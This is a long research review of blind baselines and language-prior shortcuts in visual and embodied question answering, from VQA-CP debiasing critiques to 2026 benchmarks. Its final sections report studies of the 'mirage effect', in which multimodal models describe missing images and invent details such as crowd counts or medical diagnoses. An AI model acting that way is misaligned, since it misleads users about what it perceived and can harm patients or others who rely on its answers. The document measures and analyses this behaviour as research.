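Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether HINT and SCR work because they teach a network where to look. They retrained both methods with deliberately bad guidance. In one version they inverted the human importance scores, so the network learned to rely on regions people had found irrelevant. In another they gave the regions random scores, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data, leaving nothing consistent to learn.

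The baseline, UpDn, scored 40.1%. HINT scored 48.2% with the human maps, 48.0% with the inverted ones and 48.1% with either kind of random scores. SCR scored between 49.1% and 49.2% in every case. These are averages of five runs, and none of the differences between good and bad guidance was statistically significant. The gains over the baseline therefore did not come from information about where people look.

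Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the networks forget the prior. On yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test, so anything that makes a network answer "no" less often helps. Accuracy on the training questions did fall, from 84.0% for plain UpDn to 73.9% for HINT with human maps and about 72% with random scores. Nearly all of the gain on the test came from yes/no questions, where HINT's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On "other" questions, it rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

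To test this explanation, they designed a loss with no visual guidance in it at all. UpDn gives each candidate answer a separate score between 0 and 1. The new loss adds a term that pushes all of these scores towards zero, including the right one:

L = BCE(scores, right answers) + λ·BCE(scores, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the log loss applied to each answer separately. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave a score of 48.9%, and applying it to all of them gave 48.2%, about the same as HINT.

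Why it works is less clear than the result. In an ideally trained network, the extra term would divide every score by 1 + λ and leave their order unchanged, so the network would give the same answers. The benefit must come from how a real network changes during a few rounds of this training. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't show what the network forgets or why it would lose the prior before the visual knowledge. A weaker prior might also let visual evidence the network already had determine more of the answers, which would be a real improvement but wouldn't require human attention maps.

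Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding. They counted a correct answer as properly grounded if it was most sensitive to one of the three regions that people had found most relevant. By this measure, only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded. The measure is fairly strict, since a network might respond most to a fourth region that also covers part of the right object.

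Human guidance had some effect. HINT with real human attention maps had the best grounding of all the HINT versions, and its sensitivities correlated slightly with human attention (0.10, compared with about 0.05 for HINT with random scores and 0.01 for plain UpDn). It also scored higher than HINT with random scores on the standard VQA v2 data, 61.3% against about 59.5%, although both scored below plain UpDn at 64.4%. HINT therefore taught the network a little about where to look, but this didn't cause its gain on VQA-CP. Better grounding may not explain RUBi's gain either, since RUBi raised accuracy by almost nine points while the base network's correlation with human attention rose only from 0.431 to 0.443.

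### Guessing the opposite of the training answers

Teney, Kafle and colleagues criticized the test itself in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They first objected that many methods exploit how the dataset was made. For a given question opening, the more common an answer is in training, the rarer it tends to be in the test.

They demonstrated this with a program whose only input is the opening words of a question, without the image. It counts how often each answer followed that opening in training, then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to the inverse of its count. If "no" came up 90 times and "yes" 10 times, the weights are 1/90 and 1/10, so the program outputs "yes" nine times out of ten. They also tested UpDn with its top-ranked answer removed, so that it always outputs the second-ranked one.

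Their most realistic baseline trains UpDn on extra copies of the questions, paired with randomly chosen images. For these copies, it penalizes a high score for the right answer, because nothing in the picture supports that answer. A weight controls the strength of the penalty. The idea is similar to that of the question-only adversary and RUBi. The table compares accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test with accuracy on 8,000 questions they held out from the training data.

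| Method | Held-out, all | Held-out, yes/no | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 37.6 | 70.1 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Inverted random guesses | 24.4 | 55.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| UpDn | 64.7 | 79.5 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| UpDn, favourite crossed out | 30.9 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| UpDn, random images (high weight) | 54.2 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

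Inverted guessing beat every method published at the time on yes/no and number questions, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence that a model uses the image. The published methods had gained most on these same questions. Inverted guessing got almost none of the "other" questions right, because they have too many possible answers.

The second fault was that many researchers used the test set to decide how strong a penalty should be or when to stop training. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and data held out from training would have the same mix of answers as the training set. The crossed-out version of UpDn shows how much tuning on the test set can matter. If a network gets 43% of yes/no questions right, always giving the other answer should get about 57% right, yet this version got 82%. The likely reason is that Teney and colleagues followed the common practice and reported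 each method at the point in training where it did best on the test set. For the crossed-out version, that would be a point where the network's first choice was usually wrong.

Third, most papers checked for harm to ordinary accuracy by retraining the method on VQA v2. Answers in that dataset are roughly balanced, so a method that reverses the prior has little to reverse, and the retrained model shows little harm. With the random-image method, the model retrained on VQA v2 scored only 2.7 points below plain UpDn, while the model tested on VQA-CP scored 10.5 points below it on the held-out questions.

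Teney and colleagues also raised a problem specific to HINT and SCR. The questions with human attention maps are not a random sample of the training data, and their answers resemble those in the test set more than the other training answers do. Every version of HINT, including those with random scores, was trained on these questions and could have benefited. This can't fully explain the gains, because the loss that pushes scores towards zero worked about as well on the full training set.

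### What survived

Some of the improvement was real, though small. Teney and colleagues retrained several methods on "other" questions alone, which removes the easiest ways to exploit the test's design. The random-image method then gained 2.0 points on the test (from 46.0% to 48.0%) and lost 2.3 on held-out data. Unshuffling, which divides the training data into groups and looks for patterns that hold in all of them, did best, gaining 4.7 points on the test and losing 0.8 on held-out data. These gains are more believable than the 16.5 points that the random-image method gained over plain UpDn on the full test.

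Niu and colleagues reported results for two variants of CF-VQA. The one with the higher overall test score, built on a different base network from UpDn, got 90.6% of yes/no questions right in the test but only 66.2% on held-out data resembling the training set. A model that relied on the images should do about equally well on both, so this variant had probably overcorrected and come to favour answers that were rare in training. The other variant, built on UpDn, got 74.8% of yes/no questions right in the test and 79.1% on the familiar data, where plain UpDn scores about the same. It is the better candidate for a real improvement, despite its lower overall test score of 49.7%.

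There is also evidence that the ensemble idea works when the test doesn't reward reversing the bias. In one of the artificial text tasks of Clark and colleagues, the planted cue matched the label 80% of the time in training and was random in the test. The bias product raised accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without a useful cue. But Clark and colleagues knew exactly what the cue was because they had planted it, whereas nobody has that knowledge for a photograph and a free-form question.

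Later tests avoided the reversed answers. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which keeps the training set of GQA, an existing dataset, and divides the evaluation questions by how common their answers are in context. Red is a common answer for a rose and a rare one for a violet, so a model can't succeed by always avoiding "red". Researchers can also compare the same trained model's accuracy on common and rare answers, which avoids the retraining problem. None of the debiasing methods that GQA-OOD's creators tried improved accuracy on the rare answers, according to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023). Rare answers may be harder for other reasons, since a model has seen few blue roses, but a method that made models use the image should have improved accuracy at least somewhat.

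Two further benchmarks test for more than the language prior. VQA-CE (Dancette et al., 2021) tests for shortcuts that combine the question with the image, and VQA-VS (Si et al., 2022) covers several kinds of shortcut. Suppose a model answers "surfing" whenever the question contains "doing" and the picture contains a surfboard. A question-only baseline would not expose this shortcut, because the model's answer depends on the image and changes when the surfboard is removed. But the model would still answer "surfing" when asked what a man waxing his board is doing. A debiasing method that only suppresses what a question-only model can guess would not correct this error.

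Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, asked whether a model has to be grounded to pass such tests. They measured whether each answer depended on the objects relevant to the question, and found that most correct answers did not. On GQA-OOD questions with rare answers, UpDn was right 43.7% of the time, but only 15.8% of its answers were both correct and grounded. LXMERT, a newer transformer-based network, was more accurate (47.1%) but had almost the same share of correct, grounded answers (16.1%). The pattern was the same on VQA-CP v2. This explains why grounding and test scores had been so hard to connect, since either can improve without the other.

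They then built a test that is much harder to pass without using the image. Their models received a description of each detected object (its name, attributes and position) instead of visual features, which made the objects easy to edit. If a question's answer was "cat", for example, they changed the cat's description to that of a dog or a bird and updated the correct answer to match. UpDn scored 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the edited ones, and this time most of its correct answers were grounded.

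Better input during training helped most. Object detectors make mistakes, so in ordinary training the object that a question asks about is often missing or mislabelled, which makes the visual input a less reliable guide to the answer. Reich and Schultz corrected the object descriptions in the training data and left the questions and answers unchanged. UpDn's accuracy rose to 64.4% on the edited test but only to 41.7% on the original questions. An ordinary test would have shown almost none of the difference. We can learn little about perception from the experiment, because the edited descriptions were always accurate, but it suggests that some of the reliance on priors came from unreliable visual input and not from the statistics of the answers alone.

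### The controls

The random-cue control of Shrestha and colleagues works much like a placebo in a drug trial. Researchers keep the whole training procedure but substitute noise for the signal thought to produce the gain, so any gain that remains must have another cause. Shrestha and colleagues also asked for accuracy on the training data alongside test accuracy, since a model with better grounding should not get much worse at the questions it trained on.

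Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model, with the same settings, on both the changed test and data held out from its training set. They advised researchers to focus on the "other" questions, tune baselines as carefully as new methods, and repeat runs when differences are small. If a penalty causes the improvement, a stronger penalty should also have a larger effect. For new datasets, they suggested including counterfactual examples and several degrees and kinds of shift, because researchers can design methods specifically for a single known shift.

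## Embodied question answering with the camera switched off

In visual question answering, the system is given the picture, but a robot that answers questions about a house has to find the right view itself. Das, Datta and colleagues made this a research task in *Embodied Question Answering* (2017). An agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It sees only the view from its own position and moves forward or turns in small steps until it decides to stop and answer.

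An agent that has to move can still guess, because it can answer "grey" from anywhere in the house. Das and colleagues knew about this problem. They used a program to generate questions from templates, which gave them control over the mix of answers, and they removed questions that were too predictable. For each question, they divided the entropy of its answers by the largest value it could take, and they dropped the question if this normalized entropy fell below 0.5. The filter was lenient. A question with two possible answers passes even when one of them is right about 89% of the time, so the banana question, with 90% yellow, would only just have failed.

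### Answering without entering the house

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested models that received only the question. One averaged the vectors representing the question's words and passed the result to a simple classifier. Another looked up the same question in the training data, or the one sharing the most words with it, and gave that question's most common answer.

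They compared these with the published results of two agents that could see. PACMAN has a planner that chooses a movement and a controller that decides how many times to repeat it. Neural Modular Control (NMC) breaks the task into subgoals. Both learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the agent starts 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object.

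| Method | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN | 50.2 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| NMC | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Looking up the question | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Most common answer overall | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The word-averaging model did better than the lookup. It beat both agents at every distance, except that NMC stayed ahead when starting 10 steps from the object.

The lookup worked because 927 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, even though the test houses were new. Always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset scored only 17.2%, so the useful information was which answers were common for each question. The word-averaging model answered 53% of colour questions and 52% of location questions correctly, but only 9% of questions about what was on or next to an object. Those questions were rare in training and had more varied answers.

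Poor vision also contributed to the result. Anand and colleagues gave PACMAN's question-answering network the last five frames of an ideal route to the object, and it still scored only 55.9%, a few points more than the best blind model. When the agent navigated for itself, its accuracy fell below that of the blind models. An agent that stops in the wrong room answers from irrelevant images, which can be worse than having no images.

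### The same test on two datasets

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, removed language as well as vision. They replaced one input to the published networks with zeros, which kept the architecture and parameter count the same. To separate answering from navigation, they supplied ideal visual information. For embodied question answering (EQA), this was the last five frames of the best route. For IQUAD V1, a dataset about simulated kitchens, it was a map of every object's true position. The table gives accuracy in unseen environments.

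| Input | EQA | IQUAD V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and vision | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Question only | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Vision only | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Most common answer | 19.8 | 41.7 |

The vision-only network never received the question, but it could often guess the answer from a prominent colour or the type of room, because the last frames of an ideal route show the object the question is about.

IQUAD V1 has three kinds of question: whether an object is present, how many there are (from zero to three), and whether one object is in another. The kitchens are arranged at random to weaken the link between question and answer. If the answers are evenly spread, random guessing gets 50% of the presence and containment questions right and 25% of the counting questions. The average across the three kinds is 41.7%, the same as the question-only network's score.

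The contrast points to the dataset because no blind model can do better than give each question its most common answer. The ceiling on blind accuracy is therefore

Σ P(question) × P(most common answer | question)

summed over all questions. Nothing in this expression refers to a network. On EQA the ceiling was high. Thomason and colleagues estimated that a typical question had one answer about as likely as all the others combined, and they give the example that half of the bathtubs were grey. Any competent learner could find this pattern, and the lookup of Anand and colleagues found it without a neural network. On IQUAD V1 there was almost nothing to find, so a better architecture would not have helped. The scores with vision are a different matter. The two datasets used different networks and different visual input, so we can't conclude from 64.0% and 88.3% that one network was better at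 using what it saw.

In the Matterport Room-to-Room task, where an agent follows written directions through images of real homes, the training method affected whether images helped. Thomason and colleagues first trained the agent by keeping it on the correct route whatever it predicted. In unseen homes, it then reached the goal 19.6% of the time with images and 22.1% without them. When they let the agent follow its own predictions during training, so that it saw more of each home, it succeeded 21.8% of the time with images and 13.9% without. The homes and the network were the same, so a blind agent can also outperform a sighted one because the sighted agent learned too little from its training method. The blind agents did have some information about their surroundings, since they knew when a wall blocked the way forward.

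### Pictures of the wrong house

A blind baseline usually involves training a separate model. In *Look and Answer the Question*, Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022) trained one, and also tested how a network trained with images performs when given bad ones. They used a later version of EQA with scans of real homes. The normal network scored 38.0%, a version trained without any visual input scored 36.2%, and one trained on black images scored 32.3%.

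They then kept the normal network and changed only the test images. Its accuracy fell to 26.6% with images of a different house or room, 24.6% with black images and 21.1% with random noise. Accuracy on simple colour questions fell from 52.8% to 30.7% with images of the wrong place. Accuracy on location questions stayed at 22.2% with wrong or black images, but the test set had only 15 distinct location question-answer pairs.

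Ilinykh and colleagues conclude that disturbing or removing vision has little effect on performance. This is fair for the models they trained without vision, which lost at most six points. It seems too strong for the normal network, which lost 30% of its correct answers when the images came from the wrong place. Black images and noise might lower a network's accuracy because they look nothing like its training data, but the mismatched images were ordinary views of homes. The network therefore did use its images, although it could have done almost as well on this dataset if trained without them.

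### Two worlds for every question

One remedy was to balance the answers. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (2019) introduced 19,287 yes/no questions that each involve several objects or rooms, with "yes" and "no" about equally common. Question-only models scored close to chance on them.

Balancing the answers across a whole dataset does not always prevent a model from answering correctly without looking. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset whose environments always contain dogs and never cats. If half the questions asked about dogs and half about cats, "yes" and "no" would be equally common, but a model could still get every question right without looking. A large language model may not even need training on the dataset to do this, if it already knows what homes usually contain.

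Shelton and colleagues therefore balanced the answers to each question, as VQA v2 had done with photographs. They built 312 small worlds in Minecraft, including towns, caves and deserts. To get natural questions, they recorded paid players talking during cooperative games and picked out the questions that depended on the surroundings, such as whether the houses to the southwest had cobwebs. They matched each question to two worlds with different right answers and offered those two answers as the choices. Reviewers then played through the worlds to check them. The dataset, PQB-EQA, has 424 combinations of question, world and answer, about half of which use yes/no questions.

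As with perfectly paired photographs, a blind model can't expect to beat 50% here, however good its prior is.

GPT-4o scored 50.7% without images and 82.7% with screenshots that human players had taken while finding the answers. The gap was large for both yes/no questions (50.9% and 79.6%) and the rest (50.5% and 86.1%). By the bound on pair accuracy given earlier, GPT-4o must have answered at least 65% of the questions correctly in both worlds, which it could not have done without using the screenshots. On two older benchmarks, the published gaps between models with and without visual input were 1.8 points (EQA) and 6.3 points (A-EQA), though those evaluations used different models and, for A-EQA, a different scoring method.

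The questions also require movement. Players took an average of 279 actions to answer a question, and only three recordings involved no action. But GPT-4o did not have to move, because the players had already found the right views for it.

Shelton and colleagues also checked IQUAD V1 and found that only 5 of its 128 questions were equally likely to be true or false. Most of the imbalances were presumably small, since they did not help the question-only network.

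### No-vision controls in 2026

By 2026, several embodied benchmarks included a blind score, measured without visual input. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Causal Plan, which includes 1,200 test questions about physical tasks in video, such as what must be true before an action can start. *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,000 questions about moving through 15 outdoor scenes reconstructed from a university campus. *SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,071 questions about the wearer's position and movements in 786 videos recorded with smart glasses.

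The table compares the same model's scores with and without visual input. The guessing score comes from always giving the most common answer, except for Causal Plan, where it comes from choosing at random.

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Blind | Guessing | With vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Plan, GPT-5.6-sol | Four-choice tasks | 23.7 | 25.0 | 37.8 |
| Lost on Campus, Qwen3.5-27B | Predict the view after moving | 26.5 | 27.2 | 55.3 |
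| Lost on Campus, Qwen3.5-27B | Name the movements made | 44.2 | 46.6 | 82.5 |
| Lost on Campus, Qwen3.5-27B | Keep track of an object | 33.0 | 26.0 | 50.0 |
| SAW-Bench, GPT-5.2 | All | 31.3 | 29.6 | 41.0 |
| SAW-Bench, GPT-5.2 | Shape of the route | 36.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 |

Most of the blind scores are close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. For naming movements, the blind score of 44.2% is slightly below the 46.6% for that strategy, although it would look like a serious leak if compared with the 16.7% for random choice. Two tasks do seem to leak a little. Blind models beat the most common answer by 7 points on tracking an object (1,000 questions) and by 9.5 points on the shape of the route (about 550 questions), which is more than chance would explain.

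Causal Plan also has open-ended questions, which another language model grades against a list of criteria. On those about recovering from mishaps and faulty plans, GPT-5.6-sol scored 18.9 without vision and 38.6 with it. A sensible general plan presumably earns some credit whatever the video shows. Open-ended questions have no random-guessing score for comparison, so it is hard to say what score without vision would be too high.

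The navigation controls in Zheng and colleagues' *Lost on Campus* are weaker. An agent moving at random stops within five metres of its goal 0.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Qwen3.5-27B on the same routes. Thomason and colleagues had argued against relying on random baselines, because even an agent that knows only its own past actions can learn typical routes. That objection applies less here because a blind agent would have little information to navigate by when the goal is a photograph and the starting direction is random.

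### Shortcuts that appear only after training

Some researchers try to prevent the problem when they write the questions. In *ERQA-Plus*, Yang and Fernando (2026) had GPT-4o write 1,766 multiple-choice questions, mostly about robot scenes, and instructed it to leave visual cues out of the text and make the wrong options plausible. Gemini 3 Pro then scored each question and checked it for language biases, and GPT-4o revised the weak ones. The best model tested got 83.4% right, but Yang and Fernando report no score without the images, so it is unclear how much of that result depended on seeing them. One question asks about the likely purpose of a smaller faucet on the left. The right answer is "Providing filtered water", which is a reasonable guess without the image. Gemini gave this question 10 out of 10. On a sample of 300 questions, its scores correlated only moderately with human scores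 (0.42).

*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study at the self-driving company Zoox, shows how much text bias can remain in carefully written multiple-choice questions. The researchers used ten-second videos of traffic seen from above. Each question asked what a particular road user did and gave four options. Gemini 2.5 phrased the right answer and generated the three wrong ones. The researchers spread the right answers evenly over the four positions and inspected a sample for giveaways such as length or jargon.

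Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, or 13.1 points above chance, which was a mild warning. The researchers then trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small 2-billion-parameter model, on the questions and videos together, and blanked out the video only at test time. On questions that did not offer "agent not visible" as an option, it scored 91.9%, or 66.9 points above chance. The model had evidently learned to tell the invented options from the true ones by their wording.

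To remedy this, instead of inventing wrong options, they took each one from the right answer to a different video and changed only the name of the road user. Gemini had originally written every option as a true answer, so style no longer revealed which one was right. After training on the new questions, the model scored 27.9% without video, 2.9 points above chance.

Accuracy with video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%, which suggests that much of the earlier accuracy came from the text. The researchers recovered most of this loss by also training the vision components and leaving out the answer options for part of the early training. Accuracy with video rose to 92.1%, and the blind score stayed within five points of chance. The videos had contained enough information, but the first set of questions did little to make the model learn to use it.

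Some questions included "agent not visible" as a wrong option, although it is the sensible answer to a blank video. With blank videos, the model trained on the original questions still picked the correct manoeuvre in 64.7% of these cases, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on the new questions.

The study covers one task and one small model, but it shows that a blind test of an untrained model can miss most of a shortcut. Causal Plan passes the harder test, a blind test of a trained model. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million examples from the same source as their test questions, and it still scored only 26.0% on the four-choice tasks without vision.

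### Models that do no better with the video

A blind score near chance is a good result for a benchmark, because it means that the tested model could not find the answers in the text. It does not show whether some other agent looks at its surroundings. On SAW-Bench, six open models scored between 27.7% and 31.2% with the video, while GPT-5.2 scored 31.3% without it. With the video, GPT-5.2 answered 25.8% of the questions about relative direction correctly, about the same as random choice (25.9%). These models may have ignored the video or misread it.

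Some errors show whether a model failed to use the video or misinterpreted it. Li and colleagues filmed people who walked in a straight line while turning their heads from side to side. Gemini 3 Flash described 60% of these routes as zigzags, and Qwen3-VL 235B did so for 53%. Both models seem to have detected the camera turning but misinterpreted it as a change in walking direction.

An agent that scores well above the blind ceiling must have used its visual input on some questions, but it may have guessed the others. *Beyond the Destination* (2025) tries to check this for each answer by introducing a score that depends on whether the answer is grounded in what the agent found while exploring and on how efficiently it explored. This would catch an agent that guesses "grey" from the hallway and happens to be right. Paired worlds like those of Shelton and colleagues would offer a simpler check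 if the agent had to find its own way around them.

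## Recent reasoning models tested with the images removed

On the embodied benchmarks of 2026, models without visual input mostly scored close to guessing. On older, more widely used benchmarks, the leading commercial models score well above guessing without the images, and they often write as if they had seen them. In the Stanford University study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour the mirage effect.

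### Descriptions of missing images

The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and gave them to models without attaching an image or mentioning that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The mirage rate, the percentage of responses that did neither, averaged over 60% across models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

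The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, and it reported disease more often than a normal result. In this test, they falsely told the model that one image was attached, as a medical app might do after a failed upload.

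The 2015 network could not have described an image it never received, because it only chose from a list of short answers. A reasoning model also describes the image in its reasoning trace, and Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions written with and without an image. A reader therefore can't tell from the trace whether the model received the image.

Newer models still often answer visual questions without the right image. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave models black or unrelated images in place of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt in 76% of these cases, Kimi K3 in 92% and GPT-5.4 in 97%. When the prompt asked whether the image matched the question, the models usually recognised the problem, wrongly accepting the image in only 15%, 16% and 24% of cases respectively.

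The higher figures probably overstate the problem. The judge was given only the response, so it also counted accurate descriptions of the wrong image as mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this kind with human annotators on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses to blank and wrong images. The mirage rate was 74% according to the judge and 39% according to the annotators. The two agreed well on blank images, so the original mirage rate, measured without images, is probably more reliable.

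Ahmed and colleagues blame ordinary training data, which pairs every question with the right image, so a model never learns what to write when the image is missing. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary examples alone, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. Some of this rise may come from the very short answers in the training data, because telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90%. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the right answer, reduced the rate to 6%. But the model then failed to answer 22% of the questions that came with the right image, up from 2%.

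### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also measured how well models answer benchmark questions without the images. The mirage score compares a model's accuracy in the two conditions:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

Without images, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks, three medical and three general. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

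A high mirage score shows that the text contains enough information to answer many of the questions. Some of this information is legitimate, since a written case history can point to a diagnosis without the scan. The score doesn't show that a model believed it had an image, because the prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the models to pick an option.

A current model's language prior, unlike the 2015 network's, comes from pretraining on much of what people have written, including medical textbooks and possibly the benchmarks themselves. Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that its training data included their questions or similar ones.

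Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, raised the models' accuracy both with and without the images. Higher accuracy from longer reasoning is therefore evidence of better perception only if accuracy without the images rises by less.

### Correcting for chance

The mirage score is not corrected for guessing. Asadi and colleagues report that in every test, accuracy without images was higher than the amount that images added. On yes/no questions this is almost guaranteed, because random guessing gets about 50% right and images can then add at most 50 points. The paper's own counts also include two exceptions to the claim. In one, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, so the images added 39.9 points.

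Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. They call the result chance-corrected blind retention:

ρ = (a(blind) − c) / (a(image) − c)

Here a(blind) is the accuracy without images, a(image) is the accuracy with them, and c is the accuracy expected from random guessing. For multiple-choice questions, c is the average across questions of one divided by the number of options.

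With four options, the accuracy expected from guessing, c, is 25%. Suppose one model scores 50% with images and 40% without them. Its raw ratio is 40 / 50 = 0.80, and its corrected ratio is (40 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 0.60. Suppose another model scores 31% with images and 25% without them. Its raw ratio is almost the same, 0.81, but its corrected ratio is zero because it does no better than guessing without images.

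Ye and colleagues found a similar contrast between two real benchmarks when they tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The raw ratios of accuracy without images to accuracy with them were close, at 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. On BLINK, the model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, but chance was 37.7%, so the ratio corrected for chance was only 0.27. On MathVerse, it scored 46.5% with images and 39.4% without, and chance was 26.0%, so the corrected ratio was 0.66. For two other benchmarks, MMVP and MMStar, the corrected ratio was about zero. These figures are for one small model, and a stronger one might answer more of the questions from the text alone.

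The table applies the same correction to larger models, using counts published by Asadi and colleagues. The chance score is 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has questions from 30 academic subjects, and 20% for MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
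| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The effect is smaller in recent reasoning models but still present. Without images, they keep about a third to two thirds of their above-chance accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro depends on the images more than its predecessor does, because it scores higher with them and lower without them.

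The corrected ratio becomes unstable when accuracy with images is close to chance, and it can change completely with the assumed chance score. For HallusionBench, which asks yes/no questions in free-form text, the ratio is 0.79 assuming chance is zero and −0.26 assuming it is 50%. Like any blind baseline, the ratio also doesn't show whether a model used the images when it had them.

### Guessing and pretending to see

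The study compared two ways of testing GPT-5.1 without images. In "mirage mode", the model received the usual prompt and question and was not told that the image was missing. In "guess mode", the model was also told that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess and a reason.

In mirage mode, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on MicroVQA (questions about microscope images), 43.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and 47.9% on MMMU-Pro. It scored lower on all three in guess mode. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode on 23 and in guess mode on 5, and tied on 2. If the two modes were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 trials.

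Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess the answers without seeing the images, then remove the questions it gets right. If models do better without the images when they aren't told to guess, this check misses some questions they can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two modes involve different mechanisms, and that GPT-5.1 picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it acts as if an image were present. They acknowledge that this is an inference. The model receives only text in both modes, so an imagined picture can't add information about the real one, and the maximum possible blind accuracy is the same. GPT-5.1 must therefore use the text better in mirage mode, but the experiment doesn't show how. The guessing prompt combined a mention of the missing image with requests for a guess and a reason, and any of these might have made GPT-5.1 reason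 for less time or commit less firmly to the most likely answer.

Ahmed and colleagues offer a simple model of what imagining a picture might involve. The model's answer without an image is an average of its answers to the pictures it considers likely for that question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) · p(v | q)

The sum runs over possible pictures v. In the banana example, a model that always imagines the most likely picture always answers "yellow" and is right 90% of the time. If it instead imagines a green banana one time in ten, it is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Both strategies use the same knowledge, so a gap between mirage mode and guess mode could arise without any hidden patterns.

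Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether mirage-like responses could be detected from the internal activations of two open models, with 2 and 32 billion parameters. They labelled a response to an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model instead responded that it needed an image. They then found questions for which a slight rewording changed the label, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time on radiology questions, where chance was 50%, and 57% to 68% of the time on two other benchmarks.

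Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it forms an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. The results are compatible with this distinction but don't establish it, because a classifier can detect a difference between responses without showing what caused it. The labels are also imperfect, since a model that properly examined a normal X-ray might write the same response it would have written without one. A better test, which they leave to later work, would be to change the supposed internal picture and see whether the answer changes.

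### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of such questions. On the held-out test, the model scored higher than all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays showed. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably not memorised the questions.

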